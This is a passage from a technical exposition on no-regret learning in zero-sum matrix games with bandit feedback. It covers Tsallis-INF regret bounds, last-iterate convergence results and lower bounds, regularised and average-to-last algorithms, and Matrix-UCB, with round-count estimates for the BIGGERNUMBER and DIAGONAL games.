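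The factor K follows more directly from a lower bound by Auer and colleagues. Consider a game in which the column player's move has no effect. Every row wins or loses with equal probability, except for one row that wins slightly more often. The column player cannot have any regret in this game, so the duality gap is just the row player's regret divided by T. Auer and colleagues prove that for every T ≥ K and every algorithm, some choice of the good row and its advantage produces a regret of at least √(KT)/20. With payoffs of −1 and 1 this doubles, so

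gap(x̄, ȳ) ≥ (1/10) · √(K/T)

Reaching a gap of ε in this game therefore takes at least K/(100ε²) rounds. The constants put this far below the upper bound for Exp3. At n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 1,024 rounds and the upper bound is 78 million. But both grow in proportion to K, apart from the logarithm in the upper bound.

The hard game is different for each T because the good row's advantage has to be of order √(K/T), just small enough that a player cannot reliably find the row in T rounds. In a fixed game the advantage stays the same as T grows, so faster convergence is possible.

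### How Tsallis-INF works

Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin developed Tsallis-INF for ordinary bandit problems. It has the best possible order of regret both when each machine has a fixed average payoff and when an adversary controls the payoffs, without being tuned to either case. In self-play, the opponent keeps changing but is not trying to cause regret, so neither case fits. Ito and colleagues analyse self-play when both players use Tsallis-INF.

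The algorithm works with losses. After receiving payoff r, the row player estimates the loss of the strategy it played as (1 − r)/x(i), where x(i) is the probability with which it played that strategy, and the loss of every other strategy as 0. The column player uses 1 + r in place of 1 − r. Let L(i) be the sum of all the loss estimates so far for strategy i. In round t, the player uses the mixed strategy x that minimizes

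Σ L(i) · x(i) − 4√t · Σ √x(i)

The left-hand sum favours strategies with low estimated losses. The right-hand sum is the regulariser, which rewards spreading probability over many strategies. Setting the derivative to zero gives an explicit formula,

x(i) = 4t / (L(i) − λ)²

where λ is the number below every L(i) that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Tsallis-INF lowers a strategy's probability only as the inverse square of its deficit in estimated loss, whereas Exp3 lowers it exponentially. Even bad strategies therefore remain in occasional use, and the algorithm needs no forced exploration. The deficit also shrinks when the player has not tried a strategy for a while, because its estimated loss stays the same while those of the other strategies grow. The player does not need to know T or anything about the game.

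Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* that the external regret of Tsallis-INF against any opponent is at most 8√(KT) + 2 for payoffs between −1 and 1. In self-play, the gap of the expected average strategies is therefore at most ε after about 256 · K/ε² rounds. This bound doesn't have the ln K factor of the Exp3 bound. For a gap of 0.1, it gives 2.6 × 10⁷ rounds at n = 10 and 2.7 × 10¹³ at n = 30.

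### A bound that depends on the game

The main theorem of the 2025 paper is that, if both players use Tsallis-INF, each player's external regret is at most of order

c₁ log T + √(c₂T)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the game. The paper gives two ways to calculate them.

The constants c₁ and c₂ can be defined from an equilibrium (p, q) in which the players use as many pure strategies as possible. Let I and J be the sets of rows and columns they use. Then c₂ = |I| + |J| − 2. For a row i outside I, let Δ(i) = V − u(i, q), the amount the row player loses per round by playing i against q. Let ω be the sum of 1/Δ(i) over all rows outside I, and define Δ′(j) and ω′ in the same way for the columns. Then c₁ = ω + ω′.

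The c₁ term is the regret from learning which strategies to avoid. If the opponent were fixed at q, a row outside I would have an expected payoff Δ(i) below that of the best row. A player needs about log T / Δ(i)² tries to be sure that the row is worse, and each try adds Δ(i) to the regret, for a total of about log T / Δ(i) per row. The c₂ term is the regret from learning how often to play each strategy the equilibrium uses.

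For rock-paper-scissors, c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 4, so the theorem gives regret of order √T. In the game where one player guesses the other's n-bit string, both players use all K strings at equilibrium, so c₂ = 2K − 2 and the bound is no better than the general √(KT). If the only equilibrium is pure, c₂ is 0 and only the logarithmic term remains.

The other way to calculate the constants helps when an equilibrium uses many strategies but gives nearly all the probability to one of them. Here, the coefficient of √T depends on Σ√p(i) − 1, which is 0 for a pure strategy and √K − 1 for the uniform strategy. The coefficient of log T is 2K/c, where c is the constant that relates the duality gap to the distance from equilibrium.

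Ito and colleagues illustrate this with their 2 × 2 game, in which shrinking a parameter ε moves the equilibrium closer to pure but also shrinks c. With ε = T^(−1/3), both terms are of order T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms, so the regret grows more slowly than √T. In their 512 trials at each of several values of T, the regret of Tsallis-INF grew at close to the predicted rate.

### Why regret is logarithmic when the equilibrium is pure

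Suppose the game's only equilibrium is pure, with row i\* and column j\*. Then Δ(i) is the row player's loss from switching from i\* to i while the column player stays at j\*, and it is positive for every other row. The same holds for the columns. Let N(i) be the expected number of rounds in which the row player plays i, and define N′(j) similarly for the column player. Let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is at most 1 + ln T.

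1. For Tsallis-INF, against any opponent, the row player's regret is at most 19 times the expected value of Σₜ (1/√t) · Σ √xₜ(i), where the inner sum leaves out i\*. This is small if the player concentrates on i\*.
2. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice turns this into R(row) ≤ 19√(H · ω · Σ Δ(i)N(i)). The same holds for the column player with ω′, Δ′ and N′.
3. The best fixed strategies do at least as well as i\* and j\*, so R(row) + R(column) ≥ Σ Δ(i)N(i) + Σ Δ′(j)N′(j). In other words, wrong moves always show up in the summed regret.
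4. Write R for R(row) + R(column). Adding the two inequalities from step 2 and using step 3 gives R ≤ 19√(H · (ω + ω′) · R). Dividing by √R and squaring gives R ≤ 361 · (ω + ω′) · (1 + ln T).

This technique is called self-bounding because R appears on both sides of the inequality in step 4. Regret requires wrong moves, but the bound on regret is only the square root of the loss from those moves, so regret cannot grow very large. Step 3 depends on adding both players' regrets, because what the players actually earned then cancels in a zero-sum game.

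The duality gap of the expected average strategies is R/T, so it shrinks in proportion to log T / T in a fixed game of this kind, compared with 1/√T in general. The constant 361 is very loose, and Ito and colleagues do not try to optimise constants.

The 2026 paper extends logarithmic regret to the case where only one player uses Tsallis-INF and the opponent plays arbitrarily. Regret is then measured against the value of the game, and the bound grows faster as the losses Δ and Δ′ shrink. In a 2 × 2 game where both are 0.01, the self-play bound is of order 200 · log T and the bound against an arbitrary opponent is of order 10,000 · log T. Ito and colleagues also prove that a player who cannot see the opponent's moves can't avoid this faster growth, so self-play is easier than playing against an adversary.

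### The matching lower bound

The logarithmic bound for self-play has the best possible order. Ito and colleagues prove this using games of the form A(i, j) = Δ′(j) − Δ(i), where every Δ(i) and Δ′(j) is at most 1/4. Each payoff is randomly −1 or 1, with average A(i, j). In these games, the best row is the one with Δ(i) = 0, whatever the opponent does.

Changing the sign of Δ(i) for a single inferior row i makes that row the best one. The original and altered games differ only in the payoffs of row i, so the only way to tell them apart is to play row i. An algorithm whose regret is at most of order T^c in every game, for some fixed c < 1, must have low regret in both. It must therefore play row i about log T / Δ(i)² times even in the original game, and each play adds Δ(i) to its regret. Summing over all rows and columns gives regret of order (ω + ω′) log T.

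This holds even for a single program that chooses both players' moves and records the results. Uncoupled learning is therefore no less efficient in these games, apart from constant factors. However, the theorem does not show that every game with the same ω is equally hard. For example, an algorithm designed for BIGGERNUMBER could exploit the pattern in its payoffs.

### Convergence of the last iterate

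The regret bound in step 1 has an additional negative term, which the calculation above left out. It is −2√T · D, where D measures how far the player's strategy for round T + 1 is from the strategy it is compared with. If that is the equilibrium strategy i\*, then

D ≥ Σ √x(i), summed over all i other than i\*

The sum of the players' regrets relative to i\* and j\* is at least zero, because neither player can gain by deviating from equilibrium. The negative term therefore cannot be larger than the positive one, which is of order (ω + ω′) log T. Dividing by √T shows that the expected value of D in round t is at most of order (ω + ω′) log t / √t.

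D is also at least the square root of the player's TV distance from equilibrium. The last iterate therefore converges to the equilibrium for every K. Ito and colleagues contrast this with an earlier rate of t^(−1/6) for the duality gap of the last iterate in general zero-sum games, where the equilibrium may be mixed.

The result shows that, in a fixed game, the expected square root of the duality gap is at most of order 1/√t, ignoring logarithms. This only proves that the expected gap itself is at most of order 1/√t, not 1/t, because a small fraction of runs could have a large gap. The last iterate might therefore converge more slowly than the average strategy.

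### Reading off the equilibrium from the most frequent moves

Ito and colleagues show that a user can find the equilibrium by letting both players run for a while and then reporting the move each has played most often. The players' strategies do not have to be close to the equilibrium by then.

If i\* is not the row player's most frequent move, the player chose other rows at least half the time. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most twice the expected share of rounds spent on other rows. The same bound holds for the column player, with columns in place of rows. Step 3 of the regret proof bounds the sum of the two expected shares by R/(T · Δmin), where Δmin is the smallest of the losses Δ(i) and Δ′(j). The theorem is that both most frequent moves are correct with probability at least 3/4 once T exceeds a constant times (ω + ω′)/Δmin. Repeating the procedure and taking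 a majority vote makes the probability of error as small as desired, but the user needs a rough estimate of (ω + ω′)/Δmin to know when to stop each run.

A program that controls both players can sometimes need fewer rounds. The best such algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over all the wrong rows and columns, up to logarithms. Tsallis-INF can need up to about √K times as many when a few strategies are much closer to optimal than the rest, and Ito and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with a 256 × 256 matrix. If all the losses are equal, the two formulas agree.

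### BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL

In both of these games, a player who switches alone from the all-ones equilibrium to any other string loses exactly 1. So Δ(i) = 1 for all K − 1 other strings, ω = ω′ = K − 1, and Δmin = 1. The theorems for a unique pure equilibrium then give the following.

| Guarantee for two copies of Tsallis-INF | Order of growth with K = 2ⁿ |
|---|---|
| Summed external regret after T rounds | K log T |
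| Rounds until the expected average strategies have gap ε | K/ε, up to logarithms |
| Rounds until the most frequent moves are probably correct | K |
| Rounds until the last-iterate bound becomes informative | K², up to logarithms |

The summed regret in these games counts wrong choices, so two copies of Tsallis-INF choose a string other than all-ones at most 722(K − 1)(1 + ln T) times on average in T rounds. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, so almost all choices in a long enough run are correct.

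The logarithmic bound scales as K/ε rather than the general bound's K/ε², which helps with accuracy but not with the number of strategies. For a gap of 0.1, K/ε is about 10⁴ at n = 10, 10⁷ at n = 20 and 10¹⁰ at n = 30. With the constants in the proofs included, the logarithmic bound is worse than the general one at this accuracy. At n = 10 it requires about 150 million rounds, compared with 26 million, and it becomes better only at gaps below roughly 0.015.

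The general bound also gives an explicit number of rounds that is enough to identify the equilibrium. In these games the gap equals the summed TV distance, so the chance that either player's most frequent move is wrong is at most twice the gap. A gap of 1/8 is enough for a success probability of 3/4, and Tsallis-INF reaches it within about 16,384 · K rounds. This is 4.2 million rounds at n = 8, 17 million at n = 10 and 17 billion at n = 20. The same argument gives 10 million rounds for Exp3 at n = 8. These are upper limits, but a simulation of 3,000 rounds, like Lin's, is far too short to contradict the theorems.

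The guarantee for the last iterate is weaker. The square root of a TV distance is at most 1, so a bound of order K log t / √t is uninformative until t exceeds about K². Ignoring logarithms and constants, this is 65,536 rounds at n = 8, about 10⁶ at n = 10 and about 10¹² at n = 20. The constants in the proof would multiply these figures by more than 100,000.

The K² estimate is probably pessimistic. The proof bounds D from below by the square root of the TV distance, which is accurate only when nearly all the wrong probability is on a single string. If the wrong probability is spread evenly over K − 1 strings, D is larger by a factor of about √K, and the theorem becomes informative after about K rounds.

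A rough calculation from the update rule also suggests that the probability of a wrong move scales with K. Suppose both players have nearly settled on all-ones. Each other string's loss then grows by about 1 more per round than that of all-ones, so after t rounds its estimated loss is higher by about t. For all-ones to have a probability near 1, λ must be about 2√t below the estimated loss of all-ones. The formula 4t/(L(i) − λ)² then gives each wrong string a probability of about 4/t, and all of them together about 4K/t. This calculation ignores the considerable noise in the estimates, so it is not a proof. It fits the regret theorem, because adding up 4K/t over T rounds gives about 4K ln T wrong moves per player.

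The theorems give identical bounds for BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, even though all-ones is easier to identify early on in DIAGONAL. The constants ω and Δmin depend only on the equilibrium's row and column, which are the same in both matrices. The bounds therefore cannot explain any difference in how fast an algorithm learns the two games.

The draws in DIAGONAL affect the regret bound. In the original version, where the first player wins ties, every string is an equilibrium strategy for the second player. Then |I| = 1 and |J| = K, so c₂ = K − 1, and the strategy-counting version of the theorem gives regret of order √(KT) instead of K log T.

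The theorems also assume bounded payoffs, so they do not apply directly to Lin's setup, where Gaussian noise with variance 1 can produce payoffs of any size. Each player can fix this by replacing any payoff above 1 with 1 and any payoff below −1 with −1. The expected payoff then becomes about 0.61 for a win and −0.61 for a loss, and stays at 0 for a draw. This scales down the expected payoffs without changing the equilibrium, so all the theorems hold with 0.61 in place of 1 for each Δ. The number of rounds they require changes by a factor that does not depend on n.

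## Proofs about the strategies played in the latest round

The last-iterate guarantee for Tsallis-INF applies only when the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure. If the players have to randomise at equilibrium, the usual regret bounds don't show whether the latest round's strategies are close to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the exponential weighting behind Exp3 can keep both players' strategies circling the equilibrium forever. Other algorithms converge, but the proven bounds on how many rounds they need are far larger than those for average strategies, especially when K is large.

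### Why the players circle while their averages converge

Exponential weighting is easiest to follow without noise. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors see the expected payoff of every move, and in each round they add a very small multiple of that payoff to the logarithm of the move's weight. Both start with probability 0.5 on rock and 0.25 each on paper and scissors. By symmetry, the players' strategies match in every round.

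Against this strategy, rock earns 0, paper earns 0.25 and scissors earns −0.25, so both players shift from scissors to paper. When paper becomes common, scissors earns the most, and when scissors becomes common, rock does, so the players cycle through the three strategies.

The players' strategies never get closer to the equilibrium, because the product of the three probabilities stays at its starting value of 1/32, while at equilibrium it would be 1/27. The logarithm of each probability grows at a rate equal to that move's payoff minus the player's average payoff. In this game the payoffs of the three moves add up to zero, and two players with the same strategy each earn zero on average, so the sum of the three logarithms stays constant, and so does the product. The strategies move around a loop on which each probability varies between about 0.19 and 0.5, and the duality gap between about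 0.26 and 0.54.

The average strategy over one loop is nevertheless exactly the equilibrium. Each logarithm returns to its starting value at the end of the loop, so each move's payoff averages zero over the loop. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so each move also earns zero against the opponent's average strategy. The only strategy with this property plays each move with probability one third.

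Larger steps make things worse. Let η be the step size, and let (p, q) be an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies. In one round, the summed KL divergence from (p, q) to the players' strategies (x, y) changes by

ln Σ x(i) · exp(η · u(i, y)) + ln Σ y(j) · exp(−η · u(x, j))

The exponential function is convex, so the first term is at least η · u(x, y) and the second is at least −η · u(x, y). Their sum is never negative, and it is positive unless, for each player, every strategy currently has the same payoff. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, credit Bailey and Piliouras with discovering this outward drift in 2018.

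One remedy is optimism, which means counting the most recent payoffs twice. Optimistic exponential weighting converges in the last iterate when players see the expected payoffs of all their strategies, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* cites a 2024 proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, depending on the game.

### Low regret makes players react to luck

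Real players do not see each other's mixed strategies. At best they see the moves drawn from them, and Muthukumar and colleagues prove that this randomness rules out convergence for a broad class of algorithms. Their main theorem makes five assumptions:

- Each player has two strategies, and the game's only equilibrium has both players mixing both of them. The game does not have to be zero-sum.
- A player's mixed strategy depends on the opponent's past moves but not on the player's own past moves.
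- Only the frequency of the opponent's moves matters, not their order. The rule that turns this frequency into a mixed strategy may change from round to round.
- Within any one round, this rule is monotonic: as the frequency of an opponent's move rises, the player's probability of using a given strategy never falls, or never rises.
- The player's external regret is at most of order √T against every possible sequence of opponent moves.

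If both players' algorithms satisfy these conditions, their mixed strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability 1.

The proof shows that a low-regret player has to respond to changes in its opponent's play that are small enough to occur by chance. Suppose the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy for a long time and then repeats one move for a large multiple of √T rounds. A fixed strategy that exploits this run would gain on the order of √T. To keep its regret within the bound, the player has to move a fixed distance away from equilibrium during the run. But the run changes the frequency of the opponent's moves by only about 1/√T, and chance repeatedly produces changes of that size. A player who looks only at frequencies cannot tell the difference, so it also moves away from equilibrium in response to chance.

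For example, in matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose the column player plays the equilibrium strategy, tossing a fair coin every round, while the row player uses exponential weighting with step size 1/√t in round t. If the number of heads the column player has shown is Z standard deviations above its mean, the row player shows heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2Z)). In any late round, there is about a 32% chance that Z is outside the range from −1 to 1, in which case the row player shows one side with probability above 0.88, however large t is.

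Muthukumar and colleagues extend the theorem to optimistic algorithms and to step sizes that adapt to the data. Optimism therefore stops the cycling when players see each other's mixed strategies, but not when they see only each other's moves.

The theorem does not cover Exp3, although Exp3 diverges in simulations. It is excluded because it divides each payoff by the probability of the move the player made, which makes its updates depend on the player's own moves. The argument also fails for algorithms whose regret grows faster than √T, because they only need to respond to runs longer than chance would produce. The strategies of such algorithms might therefore converge.

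### Entropy regularisation and the first finite-time guarantee

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave the first bound on how quickly the last iterate converges in matrix games under bandit feedback. Its algorithm modifies Exp3-IX, a version of Exp3 that adds a small number to the denominator of its estimates to keep them from becoming too large. The algorithm uses losses between 0 and 1, so a player with payoffs between −1 and 1 first converts each payoff r to the loss (1 − r)/2. Round t has four steps.

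1. Draw a strategy i from the current mixed strategy x, play it and observe the loss.
2. Estimate the loss of i as the observed loss divided by x(i) + t^(−3/8), and the loss of every other strategy as 0.
3. Add t^(−1/8) · ln x(k) to the estimate for every strategy k.
4. Update x by exponential weighting with step size t^(−5/8), while keeping every probability above a floor of about 1/(Kt²).

Step 3 is entropy regularisation. The logarithm is most negative for rare strategies, so this step lowers their estimated losses and makes the player use them more. In the noise-free version of rock-paper-scissors, this step turns the closed loop into an inward spiral.

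With the regularisation, the players are in effect playing a modified game that rewards them for randomising. This game has a single equilibrium, whose duality gap in the original game is of order t^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms. Each round multiplies the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the players' current strategies by about 1 − t^(−3/4) and adds noise. As t grows, the reward for randomising shrinks and the modified equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the original game, slowly enough for the players' strategies to track it.

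Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the duality gap in every round t is at most of order √K · t^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. With different parameters, the expected gap is at most of order √K · t^(−1/6). The high-probability version also bounds a player's regret against an arbitrary opponent by order T^(7/8), which is a weaker guarantee than the √T regret that the impossibility theorem assumes.

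Even without the factor √K, t^(−1/8) falls to 0.1 only at t = 10⁸. With it, reaching a gap of ε takes K⁴/ε⁸ rounds, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ for K = 256 and ε = 0.1.

These are upper bounds, but some of the slowness is real in BIGGERNUMBER. At the equilibrium of the modified game, if one strategy's expected loss is Δ higher than another's, its probability is exp(−Δ · t^(1/8)) times the other's. Losses differ by at most 1, so at t = 3,000 this factor is at least about 1/15. With K = 256, the modified equilibrium therefore gives all-ones a probability of at most 6%. Near the true equilibrium, the other strings have losses 0.5 higher than all-ones, so the modified equilibrium doesn't give all-ones 95% until about round 7 billion. Even a player that tracked the modified equilibrium perfectly would therefore appear not to converge in a run of 3,000 rounds.

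### How a good opponent hides information

Fiegel and colleagues showed in 2025 that some slowness is unavoidable when players cannot see each other's moves. Their proof uses a family of 2 × 2 games with a hidden number h between −1/12 and 1/12. The entries are the probabilities that the row player loses 1 to the column player rather than 0:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − h | 1/3 + h |
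| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player should choose each column half the time, whatever h is. The row player should choose row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6h), which is above one half if h is positive and below it if h is negative. If the row player's probability is on the wrong side of one half, the duality gap is at least |h|/2, so the row player needs to learn the sign of h.

Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + d. The row player then loses with probability

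1/2 + d/3 − 2dh in row 1, and 1/2 − d/3 in row 2.

The hidden number h appears only in the term 2dh. If the column player is exactly at equilibrium, d is 0 and both rows lose half the time, so the row player learns nothing about h. Close to equilibrium, the row player learns very slowly, because detecting a difference of size dh takes about 1/(dh)² observations. Over T rounds, the row player can therefore find the sign of h only if h² · Σ dₜ² is at least about 1.

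If the column player could deviate freely, it could help by keeping d at 1/2, and the row player would be able to detect values of h down to about T^(−1/2). But last-iterate convergence forces d towards zero, since the gap when h = 0 is at least |d|/3. The rest is a matter of comparing exponents:

1. Suppose the gap in round t is always at most of order t^(−a). Then dₜ is at most of that order too.
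2. The sum of dₜ² over T rounds is at most of order T^(1 − 2a), so the row player cannot detect values of h much below T^(a − 1/2).
3. An undetected h of that size can leave a gap of the same order. This contradicts the assumption unless T^(a − 1/2) is at most of order T^(−a), which means that a is at most 1/4.

The full theorem allows for gaps that vary from run to run. No algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than t^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap or t^(−1/3) for the expected gap. The second limit is weaker because an occasional large deviation reveals a lot about h while adding little to the expectation. The constants in the theorem are tiny (1/236 and 1/472), so it limits the exponent but doesn't show that small games take many rounds in practice.

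The theorem applies even if the players share random numbers, but not if the row player sees which column the opponent played. The row player could then estimate the entries of the payoff matrix with errors of order t^(−1/2), if every move is played often enough.

This difficulty arises when an equilibrium strategy makes several of the other player's options equally good. It does not arise in BIGGERNUMBER. An opponent who always plays all-ones beats every other string, so the row player can learn its best reply from the opponent's equilibrium play.

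### Algorithms that match the lower bound

Fiegel and colleagues give two algorithms that reach these rates. In one, Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, both players run one more step of Exp3-IX with probability t^(−1/2) in round t, and otherwise both play their current average strategies. By round t they have run about 2√t steps of Exp3-IX, so the gap of their average strategies is of order √K · t^(−1/4). The Exp3-IX steps add about t^(−1/4) to the root-mean-square gap. If the players run these steps with probability t^(−1/3) instead, the expected gap is of order √K · t^(−1/3).

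Both players have to explore in the same rounds, so they need to share a random number before the game begins. They also learn nothing in the other rounds. Fiegel and colleagues concede that these rounds serve only to satisfy the definition of last-iterate convergence.

Their other algorithm combines Exp3 with entropy regularisation of a fixed strength τ. The KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium falls as K/(τ²t), so the distance from it falls as √K/(τ√t). The regularisation adds a gap of order τ. If the players know the total number of rounds T, they can balance these two errors by setting τ to about (K/T)^(1/4), which makes the final gap of order (K/T)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. With its explicit constants, the proof requires about 3 × 10¹² rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1 when K = 256 and payoffs are between −1 and 1, compared with 1.6 × 10⁷ for the average strategies of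 Exp3.

A guarantee that holds only near a planned final round is much weaker than one that holds for every round. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* notes a trivial way to get the weaker kind, which is to run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and then play the average strategy in round T. Fiegel and colleagues extend their result to every round by restarting with increasingly long horizons and gradually phasing in each new run, but this again requires a shared random number.

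A year later, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a shared random number or a known horizon. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier −Σ ln x(i), which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Importance-weighted estimates can be huge for rarely played strategies, but the log-barrier update measures each estimate relative to 1/x(i), and on that scale it never exceeds 1. This stability allows the players to weaken the regularisation during play, roughly as t^(−1/4). With high probability, the gap is then of order t^(−1/4) in every round, up to logarithmic factors.

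The log-barrier converges slowly when there are many bad strategies, however. The bound is proportional to K · τ · t^(−1/4), where τ now sets the initial strength of the regularisation and has to be large enough for the proof to work. In BIGGERNUMBER, regularisation of current strength s keeps the probability of each wrong string at about 2s. With K = 256, s has to fall below 0.0001 before all-ones can have 95% of the probability, which takes at least 10¹⁶ rounds. The corresponding figure for the 2023 algorithm was 7 billion, despite its slower rate in t. This is because the probability of a bad strategy falls exponentially as entropy regularisation weakens, but only in proportion to the strength of the log-barrier.

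### Playing the average instead

The average-to-last reduction in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* removes the need to stabilise the learner. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm privately and plays the average of all the strategies the algorithm has produced so far. The last iterates of this procedure are therefore the average iterates of the original algorithm.

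The private algorithm still needs suitable feedback. It has to know what each pure strategy would earn against the opponent's latest private strategy yₜ, but the opponent actually plays the average of y₁, …, yₜ. Linearity solves this. Let ḡₜ be the list of expected payoffs against that average, and gₜ the list against yₜ alone. Then

gₜ = t · ḡₜ − (g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁)

so the player can recover gₜ by subtraction, without any communication. When players see all their expected payoffs, applying this to optimistic exponential weighting gives a last-iterate gap of order (log K)/T. With K = 2^n, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to n. The exponential growth in the bandit results therefore comes from the limited feedback and not from asking for last-iterate convergence.

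Under bandit feedback a player has to estimate ḡₜ, so the players hold their strategies fixed for long phases. Phase t lasts K · t⁴ · log(1/δ) rounds, where δ sets the failure probability, and in each round the players choose uniformly at random with probability 1/t. Each pure strategy is therefore played at least about t³ times, which gives estimation errors of about t^(−3/2). Multiplying by t in the formula above increases the errors to about t^(−1/2). A regret analysis shows that only the squares of these errors matter, and the squares sum to about log t over the first t phases. The gap in phase t is then about 1/t. The first t phases take about K · t⁵ rounds, so with high probability the gap in every round T is of order (K/T)^(1/5).

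The phases are very long from the start. With K = 256 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the players choose uniformly at random for the first 2,947 rounds. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds, they would update their strategies once.

*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the reduction to games in which each player picks a point from a convex set. With high probability, it obtains a gap of order t^(−1/4) times a polynomial in the dimensions of the two sets. The set of mixed strategies over K pure strategies is one such convex set, but here each player sees the exact expected payoff of the two mixed strategies rather than the payoff of one randomly drawn pair of moves. Because this feedback is less noisy, phases of about t³ rounds are enough. Maiti and colleagues say that the results are not directly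 comparable.

### How the bounds grow with K

Headline rates such as t^(−1/4) leave out K. For the log-barrier, a result on Markov games helps to fill this in. A Markov game has several states, each with its own payoff matrix, and the players' moves affect which state comes next. Such games are harder to learn because the value of a move depends on estimates of future payoffs, which change as the players learn. In October 2026 Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, combined log-barrier updates with slow, limited changes to these value estimates. The resulting gap is, up to logarithms, at most of order

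K · (L + 1)^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−9/4) · t^(−1/4)

where γ is the weight on payoffs one round later and L is a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other. The best earlier exponent, from Cai and colleagues, was slightly worse than 1/9.

A Markov game with one state and γ = 0 is an ordinary matrix game. L is then 0, and the bound reduces to K · t^(−1/4), which gives a gap of ε after K⁴/ε⁴ rounds.

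The table ignores constants and logarithms. "Per extra bit" is the factor by which the required number of rounds grows when n increases by 1 and K doubles.

| Algorithm | Gap in round t | Rounds for gap ε | Per extra bit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3-IX variant, Cai and colleagues | √K · t^(−1/8) | K⁴/ε⁸ | 16 | High probability |
| Same, other parameters | √K · t^(−1/6) | K³/ε⁶ | 8 | Expected gap |
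| Explore or exploit, Fiegel and colleagues | √K · t^(−1/4) | K²/ε⁴ | 4 | Root-mean-square gap; shared random number |
| Same, other parameters | √K · t^(−1/3) | K^1.5/ε³ | 2.8 | Expected gap; shared random number |
| Regularised Exp3, Fiegel and colleagues | (K/t)^(1/4) | K/ε⁴ | 2 | Root-mean-square gap; known horizon or shared random number |
| Average-to-last reduction | (K/t)^(1/5) | K/ε⁵ | 2 | High probability |
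| Convex sets, Maiti and colleagues | polynomial in K, times t^(−1/4) | polynomial in K, divided by ε⁴ | varies | High probability; players see expected payoffs |
| Log-barrier, Fiegel and colleagues | at least K · t^(−1/4) | at least K⁴/ε⁴ | at least 16 | High probability |
| Markov games with one state, Zhang | K · t^(−1/4) | K⁴/ε⁴ | 16 | High probability |
| Zhang's algorithm for observed moves | √(K/t) | K/ε² | 2 | Players see each other's moves |

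Among algorithms that need neither shared randomness nor extra feedback, the 2025 reduction has the best guarantee for large games at any accuracy a user is likely to want. Its bound of (K/t)^(1/5) shrinks more slowly with t than the K · t^(−1/4) bound, but it also grows more slowly with K. For K = 256 and ε = 0.1, the reduction's bound requires K/ε⁵, or about 3 × 10⁷ rounds, while the other requires K⁴/ε⁴, or about 4 × 10¹³. The K · t^(−1/4) bound becomes the smaller one only after K¹⁶ rounds (more than 10³⁸ at K = 256), when both are down to 1/K³.

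The minimum number of rounds that uncoupled players need when K is large is unknown. Fiegel and colleagues prove their lower bound using only 2 × 2 games, so it does not show how the t^(−1/4) limit changes with K. They pose the best dependence on the number of actions as an open question for games with several successive moves, where that number can be very large.

Observing the opponent's moves eliminates most of the extra rounds needed for last-iterate convergence. In 2026, Zhang and Hait et al. each proved faster rates for this setting. Zhang's bound of K/ε² rounds has the same order as the general bound for the average strategies of Tsallis-INF.

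## Algorithms that estimate the payoff matrix: proofs and counterexamples

Players who see each other's moves can match each payoff to its matrix cell, estimate the matrix and solve the estimated game by linear programming. But each player controls only its own move, so an opponent can prevent some cells from being sampled. The algorithms below differ mainly in their assumptions about rarely sampled cells. Most of their guarantees bound Nash regret against an arbitrary opponent, but such a bound does not imply convergence in self-play.

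### Matrix-UCB

In an ordinary bandit problem, a UCB ("upper confidence bound") player always picks the machine with the highest plausible average payoff. O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted this idea to matrix games. They assume that the matrix entries lie between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, and the player knows the number of rounds T. Each round has four steps.

1. For every cell (i, j), take the mean of the payoffs seen there so far, or 0 if there are none.
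2. Add a bonus of B/√N(i, j), where B = √(2 ln(2K²T²)) and N(i, j) is the number of visits to the cell, with unvisited cells counting as visited once.
3. Find the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in this optimistic matrix, and play it.
4. Observe the opponent's move and the payoff, and update that cell.

In self-play, both players have the same counts and means. The row player adds the bonus to each entry and the column player subtracts it, because each is optimistic about its own payoff.

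The proof that Nash regret is of order √(K²T), up to logarithms, has four steps.

1. With high probability, every optimistic entry is at least as large as the true entry in every round. The value of the optimistic game is then at least V.
2. The player's strategy guarantees this value in the optimistic matrix, whatever column the opponent chooses.
3. The player can therefore fall short of V only by as much as the optimistic matrix overestimates the cells in play. For a cell with N visits, this is at most 2B/√N.
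4. Over N visits, these errors add up to at most about 4B√N. The total over all cells is largest when the T visits are spread evenly over the K² cells, which gives about 4BK√T.

O'Donoghue and colleagues state the bound as 1 + 2√(K²T ln(2K²T²)). The count above gives a constant closer to 6 than to 2, but the order is the same.

### Why the bound depends on K²

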